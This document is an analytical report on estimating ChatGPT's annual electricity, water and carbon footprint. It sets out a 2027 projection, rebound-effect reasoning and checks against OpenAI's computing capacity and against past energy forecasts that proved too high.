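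Both simulations estimate the energy of a single query, so their spread does not apply to an annual total. If queries vary independently, the variation averages out over many queries. With the spread in the Microsoft simulation, the total for a billion queries would vary by only about 0.004%. The real uncertainty is much larger because some errors affect every query at once, such as a wrong guess about the model's size or how busy the servers are. A simulation of an annual total should therefore draw inputs like these once for each simulated year.

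Neither study gives probabilities for its annual or daily total. Jegham and colleagues give a minimum and a maximum for GPT-4o but use a single growth curve and a single model share. Oviedo and colleagues compare scenarios. In one, chatbots handle 10 billion ordinary queries a day, about as many as web search, and use around 1.2 TWh a year with conservative efficiency gains. Scenarios are easy to follow, but without probabilities a reader can't tell whether the highest one is plausible or nearly impossible.

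### Growth against efficiency

So far the inputs have stayed constant through the year. In practice, the number of queries grows while the energy per query may fall. If volume grows by a fraction $g$ each month and energy per query falls by a fraction $h$, monthly electricity use changes by the factor

$$(1+g)(1-h)$$

Use stays level when this equals 1, which gives the break-even rate:

$$h^{*} = 1 - \frac{1}{1+g} = \frac{g}{1+g}$$

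If queries grow 20% a month, as Jegham and colleagues assumed for early 2025, energy per query has to fall by 16.7% a month to keep the total constant. Over a year, it has to fall to about a ninth of its starting value. The table assumes months of equal length.

| Monthly fall in energy per query | Monthly change in electricity | December compared with January | Year's total compared with January's rate all year |
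|---|---|---|---|
| None | +20% | 7.4 times | 3.3 times |
| 5% | +14% | 4.2 times | 2.3 times |
| 10% | +8% | 2.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 16.7% | 0% | the same | the same |
| 25% | −10% | 0.3 times | 0.6 times |

The last row roughly matches the pace of Google's 33-fold fall in energy per query. At that pace, even a service growing by 20% a month would use less electricity each month than the month before. A much smaller fall, of 30% over a year, would offset growth of 3% a month, the rate at which ChatGPT's weekly users increased in the year to July 2026.

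The fall in Google's energy use per query can't simply be extrapolated, because much of it came from steps an operator can take only once or a few times. Machine utilisation can't exceed 100%, and Google's data centres, with a PUE of 1.09, could cut their total energy use by at most another 8% by eliminating cooling and power-conversion overhead. Two more years at the same rate would bring the median Gemini query to about 0.0002 Wh, or 0.8 joules, whereas Rottenberg and colleagues cite measurements of about 3 joules for a single token on open models without optimisation.

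Oviedo and colleagues expect known techniques to cut energy per query 8- to 20-fold. If operators took two years to achieve this, energy per query would fall by an average of 8% to 12% a month and then level off. That would more than offset 3% monthly growth in queries, but not 20% growth.

Operators can also use efficiency gains to provide better answers. Jegham and colleagues estimate that a short query with minimal reasoning takes about 60% more energy on GPT-5 than a short query did on GPT-4o, the default model it replaced.

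### When efficiency raises use

The calculation above treats the number of queries and the energy per query as independent. If using less energy per query leads people to send more queries, part of the saving disappears. Economists call this the rebound effect. When total consumption rises as a result, it is called the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

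The size of the effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, $\eta$, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the price of a query falls in line with its energy,

$$E \propto e^{\,1-\eta}$$

If the energy per query halves, total electricity also halves at an elasticity of 0, falls by 29% at 0.5, stays the same at 1, and rises by 15% at 1.2.

No one appears to have measured this elasticity for chatbots. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026), a paper on the energy demand of computation, cites two estimates for rented cloud computers as the closest substitutes. One, for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013, is 1.2, and the other is about 0.5. Because one is above 1 and the other is below it, they don't settle whether efficiency would raise or lower the total.

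Neither describes a chat user well, because most ChatGPT users pay nothing and subscribers pay a flat monthly fee. A cheaper query doesn't change what either group pays, but it lets OpenAI afford to offer more, such as higher usage limits, larger models and more reasoning. A rebound in chat is therefore more likely to mean heavier queries than more of them.

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that efficiency used to limit the energy used by computing because demand for computing was finite, and that reasoning models have removed that limit. The argument has some merit, because people have only so much time to read answers, but a model can produce any amount of intermediate reasoning that nobody reads.

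There is good evidence that AI use grows as efficiency improves. *Expert Assessment* cites a 2022 finding by Meta that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged new uses. Rottenberg and colleagues report that data centres worldwide handled 340% more work in 2022 than in 2015 and used 20% to 70% more electricity, excluding cryptocurrency. Total use therefore rose even though the energy needed per unit of work fell by roughly 60% to 75%.

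It is much harder to show that efficiency caused the growth. Between 2015 and 2022 the number of internet users also rose by 78%, and cloud computing, video and social media would have expanded data centres anyway. Jegham and colleagues invoke the Jevons paradox for chatbots, but their projection bases growth on user counts and doesn't test what caused it.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which covers the market for AI models that developers pay for by the token, is the most detailed attempt to separate the effect of price on tokens per request from other causes. It found no clear effect. Coding agents used 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October, while quality-adjusted prices fell, a pattern consistent with a large rebound. However, the estimated response to a 1% fall in price ranges from 0.12% more tokens per request to 0.19%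 fewer, depending on how the price changes are isolated. The estimate of 0.19% fewer comes from a version that failed a standard statistical test. Capability had a much stronger association with tokens per request, because developers give harder tasks to better models.

Data from ChatGPT's business plans point in the same direction. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI's economists covering 20 April to 22 November 2026. Weekly requests to the largest reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active user, while requests of all kinds rose 1.4-fold, so the largest models' share of requests grew 2.5-fold.

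The study does not give that share. If it rose from 10% to 25%, and such a request takes ten times as much energy as an ordinary one, the average energy per request rose by 71%. With 40% more requests, each user's electricity use would have risen 2.4-fold. Across 19 departments, use of the largest models tended to grow faster where a new model had improved more on a benchmark of professional tasks, though the correlation was a modest 0.34.

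User numbers offer little support for a strong rebound, since their growth slowed in the year after July 2025.

A projection that lowers the energy per query for efficiency should also update last year's query mix. If better chips and software halve the energy of a given answer, some of that saving will probably go into longer reasoning.

### An illustrative projection for 2027

The projection below starts from the late-2026 estimate of 4.4 billion queries a day, which is based on the 1.2 billion weekly users in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). It covers only text queries, uses location-based carbon emissions, and excludes hardware manufacturing.

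| | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users, December 2026 | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion | Announced in September, assumed unchanged |
| Queries per user per week | 26 | 26 | 39 | Calculated from July 2025 data; the high value is a guess |
| Queries a day, December 2026 | 4.4 billion | 4.4 billion | 6.6 billion | Calculated |
| Monthly growth in queries during 2027 | 0% | 3% | 5% | Guess |
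| Average queries a day in 2027 | 4.4 billion | 5.4 billion | 9.2 billion | Calculated |
| Share of long reasoning queries | 0% | 10% | 10% | Guess |
| Efficiency gain over 2025 models and chips | 1.5 to 3 times | 1.5 to 3 times | None | Range from Oviedo and colleagues |
| Average energy per query | 0.33 Wh | 0.8 Wh | 1.7 Wh | Simulated by Oviedo and colleagues for the mixes above |
| **Electricity** | **0.53 TWh** | **1.6 TWh** | **5.7 TWh** | Calculated |
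| Water per kWh | 1.29 L | 3.41 L | 4.62 L | Published factors; choice assumed |
| **Water** | **0.7 billion L** | **5.3 billion L** | **26 billion L** | Calculated |
| Carbon per kWh | 0.332 kg | 0.353 kg | 0.42 kg | Grid averages; choice assumed |
| **Carbon** | **0.18 million t** | **0.55 million t** | **2.4 million t** | Calculated |

The low case uses the factors in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. The central case uses the Azure factors from the GPT-4o projection. The high case takes its water factor from the later version of that study and its carbon factor from the world average.

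The central case's 3% growth is the rate at which weekly users increased in the year to July 2026. This is cautious given ChatGPT's surge to 1.2 billion weekly users, but the faster growth reported earlier did not last. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week* cites a CNBC report that Altman told employees in early 2026 that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month. Between February and July, weekly users grew by about 2% a month. If queries grew by 10% a month from 4.4 billion a day, the 2027 average would be about 8.6 billion a day, still below the high case.

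In the central case, electricity use is about 1.1 kWh per weekly user over the year. The high case uses 3.6 times as much electricity as the central case because it assumes 1.7 times as many queries and 2.1 times as much energy per query. It is less likely than either assumption alone because it needs both to hold. If the two are independent, adding the squares of the logarithms of the factors puts the upper end of the likely range at about 4 TWh. The same calculation raises the lower end from 0.53 to about 0.6 TWh.

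The central case assumes that efficiency gains do not affect the number of queries. A rebound in queries would also raise the total, to about 2.3 TWh with an elasticity of 0.5 and about 3.9 TWh with an elasticity of 1.2. The higher figure exceeds the 3.3 TWh that the central case's queries would use without any efficiency gain.

The share of long queries is the weakest assumption in the table. Doubling it to 20% in the central case adds about 0.9 TWh, while assuming no growth in queries subtracts only 0.3 TWh. The starting volume is also probably too low, because OpenAI found that people send more messages the longer they use ChatGPT.

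Several uses of ChatGPT fall outside the table:

- **Images.** At 1.5 billion images a week and the UN University's 2.9 Wh each, images would add about 0.23 TWh.
- **Agents.** The invented example of agent tasks given earlier would add about 0.29 TWh with caching.
- **Business plans.** An allowance of a tenth more queries would add about 0.16 TWh to the central case.

With these included, the central case rises from 1.6 to about 2.2 TWh. The allowance for agents could easily be too small. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, its programming agent, Codex, produced 64% of the combined Codex and ChatGPT output tokens for enterprise customers in June 2026. For those customers, a projection based on chat messages alone would miss nearly two thirds of the output.

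## Checking projections against chips, power capacity and past forecasts

All the projections so far are bottom-up, meaning they multiply the energy of one query by a number of queries. A top-down estimate starts from a larger quantity that outsiders can see, such as a company's power capacity or the number of AI chips sold, and calculates how much of it a chatbot could account for. This is a poor way to estimate the energy of one query, but it caps the total, because ChatGPT can't use more electricity than OpenAI's machines can draw.

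For a year of 8,760 hours, the calculation is

$$E_{\text{chat}} = P \times 8{,}760 \times \ell \times s$$

where $P$ is the company's average capacity over the year, $\ell$ is the fraction of that capacity the machines really draw, and $s$ is the chatbot's share of the electricity they use. OpenAI publishes neither $\ell$ nor $s$. Since neither can exceed 1, $P$ alone sets an upper limit.

### OpenAI's capacity in gigawatts

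OpenAI is the only leading AI developer to have published its computing capacity over several years. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) treats these as year-end figures for all the data centres OpenAI rents, and converts the 2025 figure to the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips.

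OpenAI appears to have published only contracts and plans for 2026. In April it announced, in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), that it had secured more than 10 GW in the United States, over 3 GW of it in the previous 90 days. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reports that this figure refers to signed contracts, and very little of the capacity was running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put OpenAI's most advanced US site, at Abilene in Texas, at 0.6 GW that month. An investor memo reported by Quartz (2026) forecast capacity in the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts within a year and 30 GW by 2030. The most useful number for checking a 2026 projection is an outside forecast, cited by Epoch AI, of 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year.

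An analyst who divides the 10 GW of contracts by a billion users will get a figure several times too high for 2026.

### What the ceiling rules out

The table converts some of the annual totals into constant power and compares them with the capacity OpenAI had, or probably has, for all its work.

| Projection | Electricity a year | Constant power | OpenAI's capacity | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
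| Worked example, 0.34 Wh per query | 0.31 TWh | 0.035 GW | 1.9 GW (end of 2025) | 2% |
| BestBrokers, first total | 17.23 TWh | 1.97 GW | 1.9 GW (end of 2025) | 104% |
| BestBrokers, March 2026 | 22.15 TWh | 2.53 GW | 1.9 GW (end of 2025) | 133% |
| Central case for 2027 | 1.6 TWh | 0.18 GW | 5–6 GW (forecast, end of 2026) | 3–4% |
| High case for 2027 | 5.7 TWh | 0.65 GW | 5–6 GW (forecast, end of 2026) | 11–13% |

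BestBrokers' first total would have needed slightly more than all of OpenAI's capacity, running at full power all year. The March total has to be compared with an average for 2026, because capacity was growing quickly. If capacity rises at a steady percentage rate from 1.9 GW to between 5 and 6 GW over the year, it averages 3.2 to 3.6 GW. The March total's average draw of 2.53 GW is between 71% and 79% of that. Using 22 TWh in 2026 is therefore physically possible, but it is more than OpenAI could plausibly spare from its other work, such as training and serving other customers.

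Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and development, which includes training, and inference, which means running finished models for users. If OpenAI's capacity grew at a steady percentage rate from 0.6 to 1.9 GW over 2025, it averaged about 1.1 GW. Running every machine at full power all year would have used about 10 TWh, so inference of all kinds used at most about 5 TWh.

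This also puts an upper limit on the average energy per query. ChatGPT handled roughly 850 billion queries in 2025, so if it had used all 5 TWh, each query would have averaged about 5.8 Wh.

OpenAI's spending implies a similar limit on energy per query. Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and a projection that about $9 billion of that would go to research and development. The remaining $7 billion comes to 0.8 cents for each of the 850 billion queries. At $2 an hour for an H100, 0.8 cents rents the chip for about 15 seconds, during which it and its share of the building use about 4.3 Wh.

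Both limits are far below the 18.9 Wh that BestBrokers used and far above Altman's 0.34 Wh. De Vries's 3 Wh is also below both limits, although at that rate text chat alone would have used about half of the inference ceiling. The capacity figures are therefore good evidence against the largest published totals, but they give little support to any particular small one.

Counting chips gives the same answer as counting gigawatts for the worked example. Epoch AI estimates that a typical GPT-4o answer occupies one H100 for about a second. At that rate, 2.5 billion queries a day would occupy about 29,000 chips full time, or 1.7% of the 1.7 million.

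### What uses the rest

If text chat takes a few per cent of OpenAI's capacity, other uses must take nine tenths or more. About half is research. The final training run for a released model is only a small part of that research, since Epoch AI found that experiments took most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Even the biggest training runs use a modest amount of electricity compared with a fleet of this size. Ritchie cites 0.31 TWh for training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which is as much as the worked example's estimate for a year of ChatGPT.

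Other companies' software probably accounts for the largest part of the inference half. OpenAI (2026) reported in March that developers were sending more than 15 billion tokens a minute through its models, or 7.9 quadrillion a year. If nine tenths of those were input and a tenth output, this traffic would use about 1.7 TWh a year at the GPT-4o rates used earlier (0.12 Wh per thousand tokens read and 1.1 Wh per thousand written), compared with about 0.55 TWh for text chat in late 2026 at Altman's average. The nine-to-one split is a guess, and caching would reduce the energy used for reading, but the estimate would have to be much too high for this traffic to use as little electricity as chat.

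Agents may soon rival it. Ritchie considers a heavy user who gives an agent 24 tasks a day at 100 Wh each, or 2.4 kWh a day. A million such users would consume 600 GWh over 250 working days. OpenAI's own staff are an extreme case. In *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar wrote that agentic work through Codex made up 99.8% of the company's weekly output tokens. Images, voice and the business plans take further shares, based on the rough figures given earlier.

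Some capacity is idle at any given moment because OpenAI has to rent enough machines for the busiest hour, and Friar acknowledged that capacity sometimes exceeds usage. New buildings also fill slowly. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* notes that operators often request a bigger grid connection than they need at first, then add servers over time. A gigawatt of capacity therefore rarely uses the 8.76 TWh a year that it would at constant full power. Smith (2025), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, warned energy planners about converting capacity to annual electricity use this way, because the industry quotes a building's rated capacity, while Berkeley Lab, the US government laboratory where Smith works, counts the electricity the building consumes.

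Epoch AI presumes that the gigawatt total for OpenAI excludes the machines Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models on Azure. Including them might raise the total by about 25%, and by 50% at most. Those machines don't run ChatGPT, so including them wouldn't change the upper limit on the chatbot's power use.

### De Vries's 2023 calculation

The estimate behind the old 3 Wh figure looks top-down. Contrary Research's *How Much Energy Will It Take To Power AI?* (2024) sets out the steps:

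- 3,617 servers × 6.5 kW × 24 hours = 564 MWh a day
- 13 million daily users × 15 queries = 195 million queries a day
- 564 MWh ÷ 195 million = 2.9 Wh per query

SemiAnalysis calculated the 3,617-server figure in its cost model from assumed users, queries and answer lengths, not from a count of real servers. Dividing those servers' energy use by the number of queries therefore only reproduced the energy per query implied by the assumptions.

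De Vries also estimated how much electricity Google would use if it answered every search with a model like ChatGPT. Contrary Research multiplied 9 billion searches a day by 2.9 Wh and got about 9.5 TWh a year. De Vries's main figure was about three times as high, at 29.2 TWh, roughly Ireland's electricity consumption. It was based on a different SemiAnalysis estimate, that Google would need 512,821 servers, and works out to 8.9 Wh per search. The IEA calculated 3.65 TWh a year for 10 billion text queries a day.

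He did not expect Google to reach 29 TWh soon, because Nvidia was on course to deliver about 100,000 AI servers in 2023 and Google would have needed five years of output at that rate. He then estimated electricity use by multiplying server supply by rated power. If Nvidia shipped 1.5 million servers in 2027, those servers would use 85 to 134 TWh a year at full load. Both estimates appeared in the same short article, but newspapers mostly repeated the search scenario and the 3 Wh figure.

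### Counting chips instead of queries

In a second *Joule* article, published in 2025, de Vries estimated AI's electricity use from chip production instead of queries. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through a packaging step at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and financial analysts track how many silicon wafers TSMC can package in a year. He estimated how many AI chips that capacity allowed and multiplied the number by the power of the systems they go into. Hardware made in 2023 and 2024 could draw 5.3 to 9.4 GW, or 46 to 82 TWh over a year. With the packaging capacity planned for 2025, AI's demand could reach 23 GW by the end of that year, or about 200 TWh a year.

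The IEA's estimate for AI-focused data centres in 2025 is 155 TWh, an average of 17.7 GW, which falls between de Vries's figures for the start and end of the year. The agreement is reassuring but isn't independent confirmation, because the IEA also bases its estimate on hardware, using server shipments. The two estimates also count different things as AI use, since some AI chips run in ordinary data centres and AI-focused data centres also do other work.

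A paper he published in *Patterns* in December 2025 converts those gigawatts into carbon and water. It puts AI's footprint for 2025 at 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes of CO2 and 312.5 to 764.6 billion litres of water. Dividing the low figures by 82 TWh and the high figures by 200 TWh gives about 0.4 kg of CO2 and 3.8 litres of water per kWh in both cases, so the ranges are wide only because the power estimate is uncertain. The water factor includes water used at power plants and is close to the 3.41 litres per kWh for Azure in Jegham and colleagues' first set of factors. The worked example for ChatGPT is between 0.14% and 0.34% of either footprint.

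Chip counts give only the power that hardware could draw, so an analyst still has to assume how heavily owners use it and how long it takes to install. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on whether installation takes one quarter or two.

### Data-centre totals and one chatbot's share

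According to the IEA, the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before, while consumption at AI-focused sites grew by 50%. The agency projects that all data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, and that consumption at AI-focused sites will triple.

The two earlier estimates for ChatGPT's text queries in 2025, 0.29 and 0.68 TWh, are 0.2% to 0.4% of the electricity used by AI-focused data centres and around 0.1% of that used by all data centres. BestBrokers' figure of 22.15 TWh would be 14% of the AI-focused total. Epoch AI estimates that all of OpenAI's activities together accounted for 10% to 15% of the world's running AI computing at the end of 2025, and a smaller share a year earlier.

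This also helps explain how AI-focused data centres can use 155 TWh when chat uses so little, a puzzle Ritchie raises. Part of the answer is that the companies behind the famous chatbots don't own or rent most AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) together had less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos and posts, choose advertisements or run other companies' models. Ritchie thinks the most plausible explanation is diffuse uses such as AI summaries in search results, content moderation and translation.

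Berkeley Lab's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) estimates that data centres could use 11.8% of US electricity by 2030, with scenarios from 9.5% to 15.3%. Marshall (2026), in *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, puts the current share at roughly 4.5%. Smith's slides on the previous edition of the Berkeley Lab report give 176 TWh for 2023 and a projected 325 to 580 TWh for 2028. The central case for 2027 is 1.6 TWh, which would be 0.3% to 0.5% of the 2028 projection if every query ran on American machines.

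### Earlier forecasts that went wrong

Projections of computing's electricity use have a poor record, and the best-known failures were all too high.

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity, and that the digital economy could be using half the grid's power within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Berkeley Lab checked the inputs and found the internet figure about eight times too high, mainly because it assumed too much power per device. Mills had allowed about 1,000 watts for a personal computer and its accessories, several times what real ones drew. In 2001 the laboratory estimated that all office and network equipment used 74 TWh a year, about 2% of US electricity, or 3% with telecommunications and electronics manufacturing added. More than 25 years after the *Forbes* article, US data centres still use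 less than 8% of the country's electricity.

The 8,000 TWh often quoted for data centres in 2030 is the worst case from a 2015 paper by Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler. Their expected case was about 3,000 TWh and their best case about 1,100 TWh. The IEA's current central projection of 950 TWh is below all three, and Ritchie notes that the IEA's other scenarios for 2030 are within about 100 TWh of it.

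Data traffic did grow, but the forecast underestimated efficiency gains. Its worst case assumed that the electricity used per unit of traffic would fall by about 5% a year. Eric Masanet and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2020 that the energy used per unit of data-centre computing had fallen by about 20% a year since 2010, so computing grew more than sixfold by 2018 while electricity use rose only 6%. After ten years, a 5% annual fall leaves 60% of the original energy per unit, while a 20% fall leaves 11%. Traffic and computing aren't the same unit, but a gap that large explains most of the forecast's error. An analyst who holds the energy of a ChatGPT query constant for several years makes the same mistake to a greater degree, by assuming no efficiency gain at all.

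In 2019, news outlets reported that half an hour of Netflix caused 1.6 kg of CO2, based on work by The Shift Project, a French think tank. George Kamiya of the IEA found that the figure assumed far more data per hour than Netflix sends. The think tank then explained that a staff member had confused bytes with bits in an interview, and cut the figure eightfold, to 0.2 kg. Kamiya later lowered his own estimate to about 18 grams as better measurements appeared, which is about one-eleventh of the corrected figure. The remaining gap came mostly from old figures for the electricity that networks and data centres need per gigabyte.

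Chatbot estimates contain errors similar to all three. De Vries's use of full rated power resembles Mills's use of 1,000 watts, and attaching the water use of an image to a text prompt, as some news stories do, is like swapping bits and bytes.

An important exception is Berkeley Lab's 2016 forecast that US data centres would use about as much electricity in 2020 as in 2014, roughly 70 TWh. By 2023 they were using 176 TWh. The forecast assumed that efficiency gains would keep cancelling growth, as they had for several years, and did not anticipate the arrival of servers packed with GPUs. *LBNL Data Center Energy Reports*, an annotated comparison, compares the 2016 forecast with the laboratory's 2024 report, which allowed for consumption to triple in about five years.

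### Whether AI growth is different

People who expect AI to break the pattern have good evidence. The IEA reports that the capacity of specialised AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, and that the largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025 and plan to raise that by 75% in 2026. OpenAI's own capacity rose 9.5-fold in two years. Forecasters have also been raising their projections. EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electricity companies, expects data centres to use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, about 60% more than it projected in 2024. EPRI counts sites that are planned or under construction, and Berkeley Lab reaches a similar range by counting equipment shipments.

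De Vries's supply forecast supports the same conclusion. The IEA's figure for AI-focused data centres in 2025, 155 TWh, is above the 85 to 134 TWh he forecast for servers sold in 2027. The comparison is loose, since his figure covers one company's production in one year, without cooling, while the IEA's covers everything installed. Even so, it is hard to call his forecast alarmist.

Some of the savings that held down electricity use in the years covered by earlier forecasts also cannot be repeated. In the 2010s, for example, companies moved their computing out of small, badly run server rooms into large cloud data centres.

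However, the IEA says the energy used per task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. The agency also left its 2030 projection almost unchanged in 2026, despite the investment boom, because shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections make the fastest scenarios less likely. It sees more room for a surprise after 2030.

The evidence of growth in data-centre electricity use doesn't show that chat is causing it. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025. Even if ChatGPT's text queries had used all of OpenAI's 5 TWh inference ceiling, they would have accounted for about 3% of those data centres' total. A forecaster can expect data-centre demand to double by 2030 and still think that 20 TWh for ChatGPT is wrong. People confuse the two forecasts partly because the chatbot is the only part of the industry most of them see.

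The method behind an estimate matters more than the institution that publishes it. Oviedo and colleagues found that the IEA's 2025 per-query estimates for two open models, 1.25 and 2.25 Wh, were several times too high because they left out batching. The IEA's total for data centres did not have this error because it was based on server shipments.

### What disclosure would replace the guesswork

OpenAI could replace the whole calculation by publishing the electricity it used in a year to answer ChatGPT's users. It could also publish the two factors missing from the top-down formula, the average load on its machines and ChatGPT's share of that load. For example, a 70% load and a 10% share in 2025 would give a total of about 0.7 TWh. A company might be more willing to publish these percentages because they reveal less about its costs than the energy per query does.

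The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. If they haven't measured it, they can estimate it from the computing used. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request but needn't publish it. The Act's code of practice calls for the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, but for inference it calls only for a benchmark of the amount of computation.

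A separate EU law, the Energy Efficiency Directive, requires data centres in the EU with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their electricity, water, PUE and renewable energy to a European database every year. The public sees these figures as national totals. Each report covers a whole building, so a data centre that serves both ChatGPT and a bank's website reports combined figures.

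The United States has no equivalent federal rule. California's SB 253, as passed in 2023, requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue to report their own emissions from 2026 and their suppliers' from 2027. OpenAI is well over that threshold, with more than $20 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2025. Because it rents most of its machines, much of ChatGPT's carbon would probably be reported as supplier emissions, in a total that also includes training, construction and everything else the company buys.

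The 2026 proposals go further. The IEA has called for technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically, and *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* suggests quarterly reporting for services as well as sites. Companies have so far tended to make promises about sites. OpenAI, for example, has pledged to publish the water and power use of its US data centres and to submit its planned site in Georgia to an annual independent public audit.

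A site's water report can be accurate but misleading if it covers only cooling and leaves out the water used to generate the site's electricity. OpenAI says cooling the completed Abilene site will take about as much water a year as four average households use, because the water circulates in sealed pipes. The 0.6 GW already running there in April 2026 would use about 5.3 TWh a year at full load. At the US average for power plants, generating that electricity would evaporate around 16 billion litres of water.
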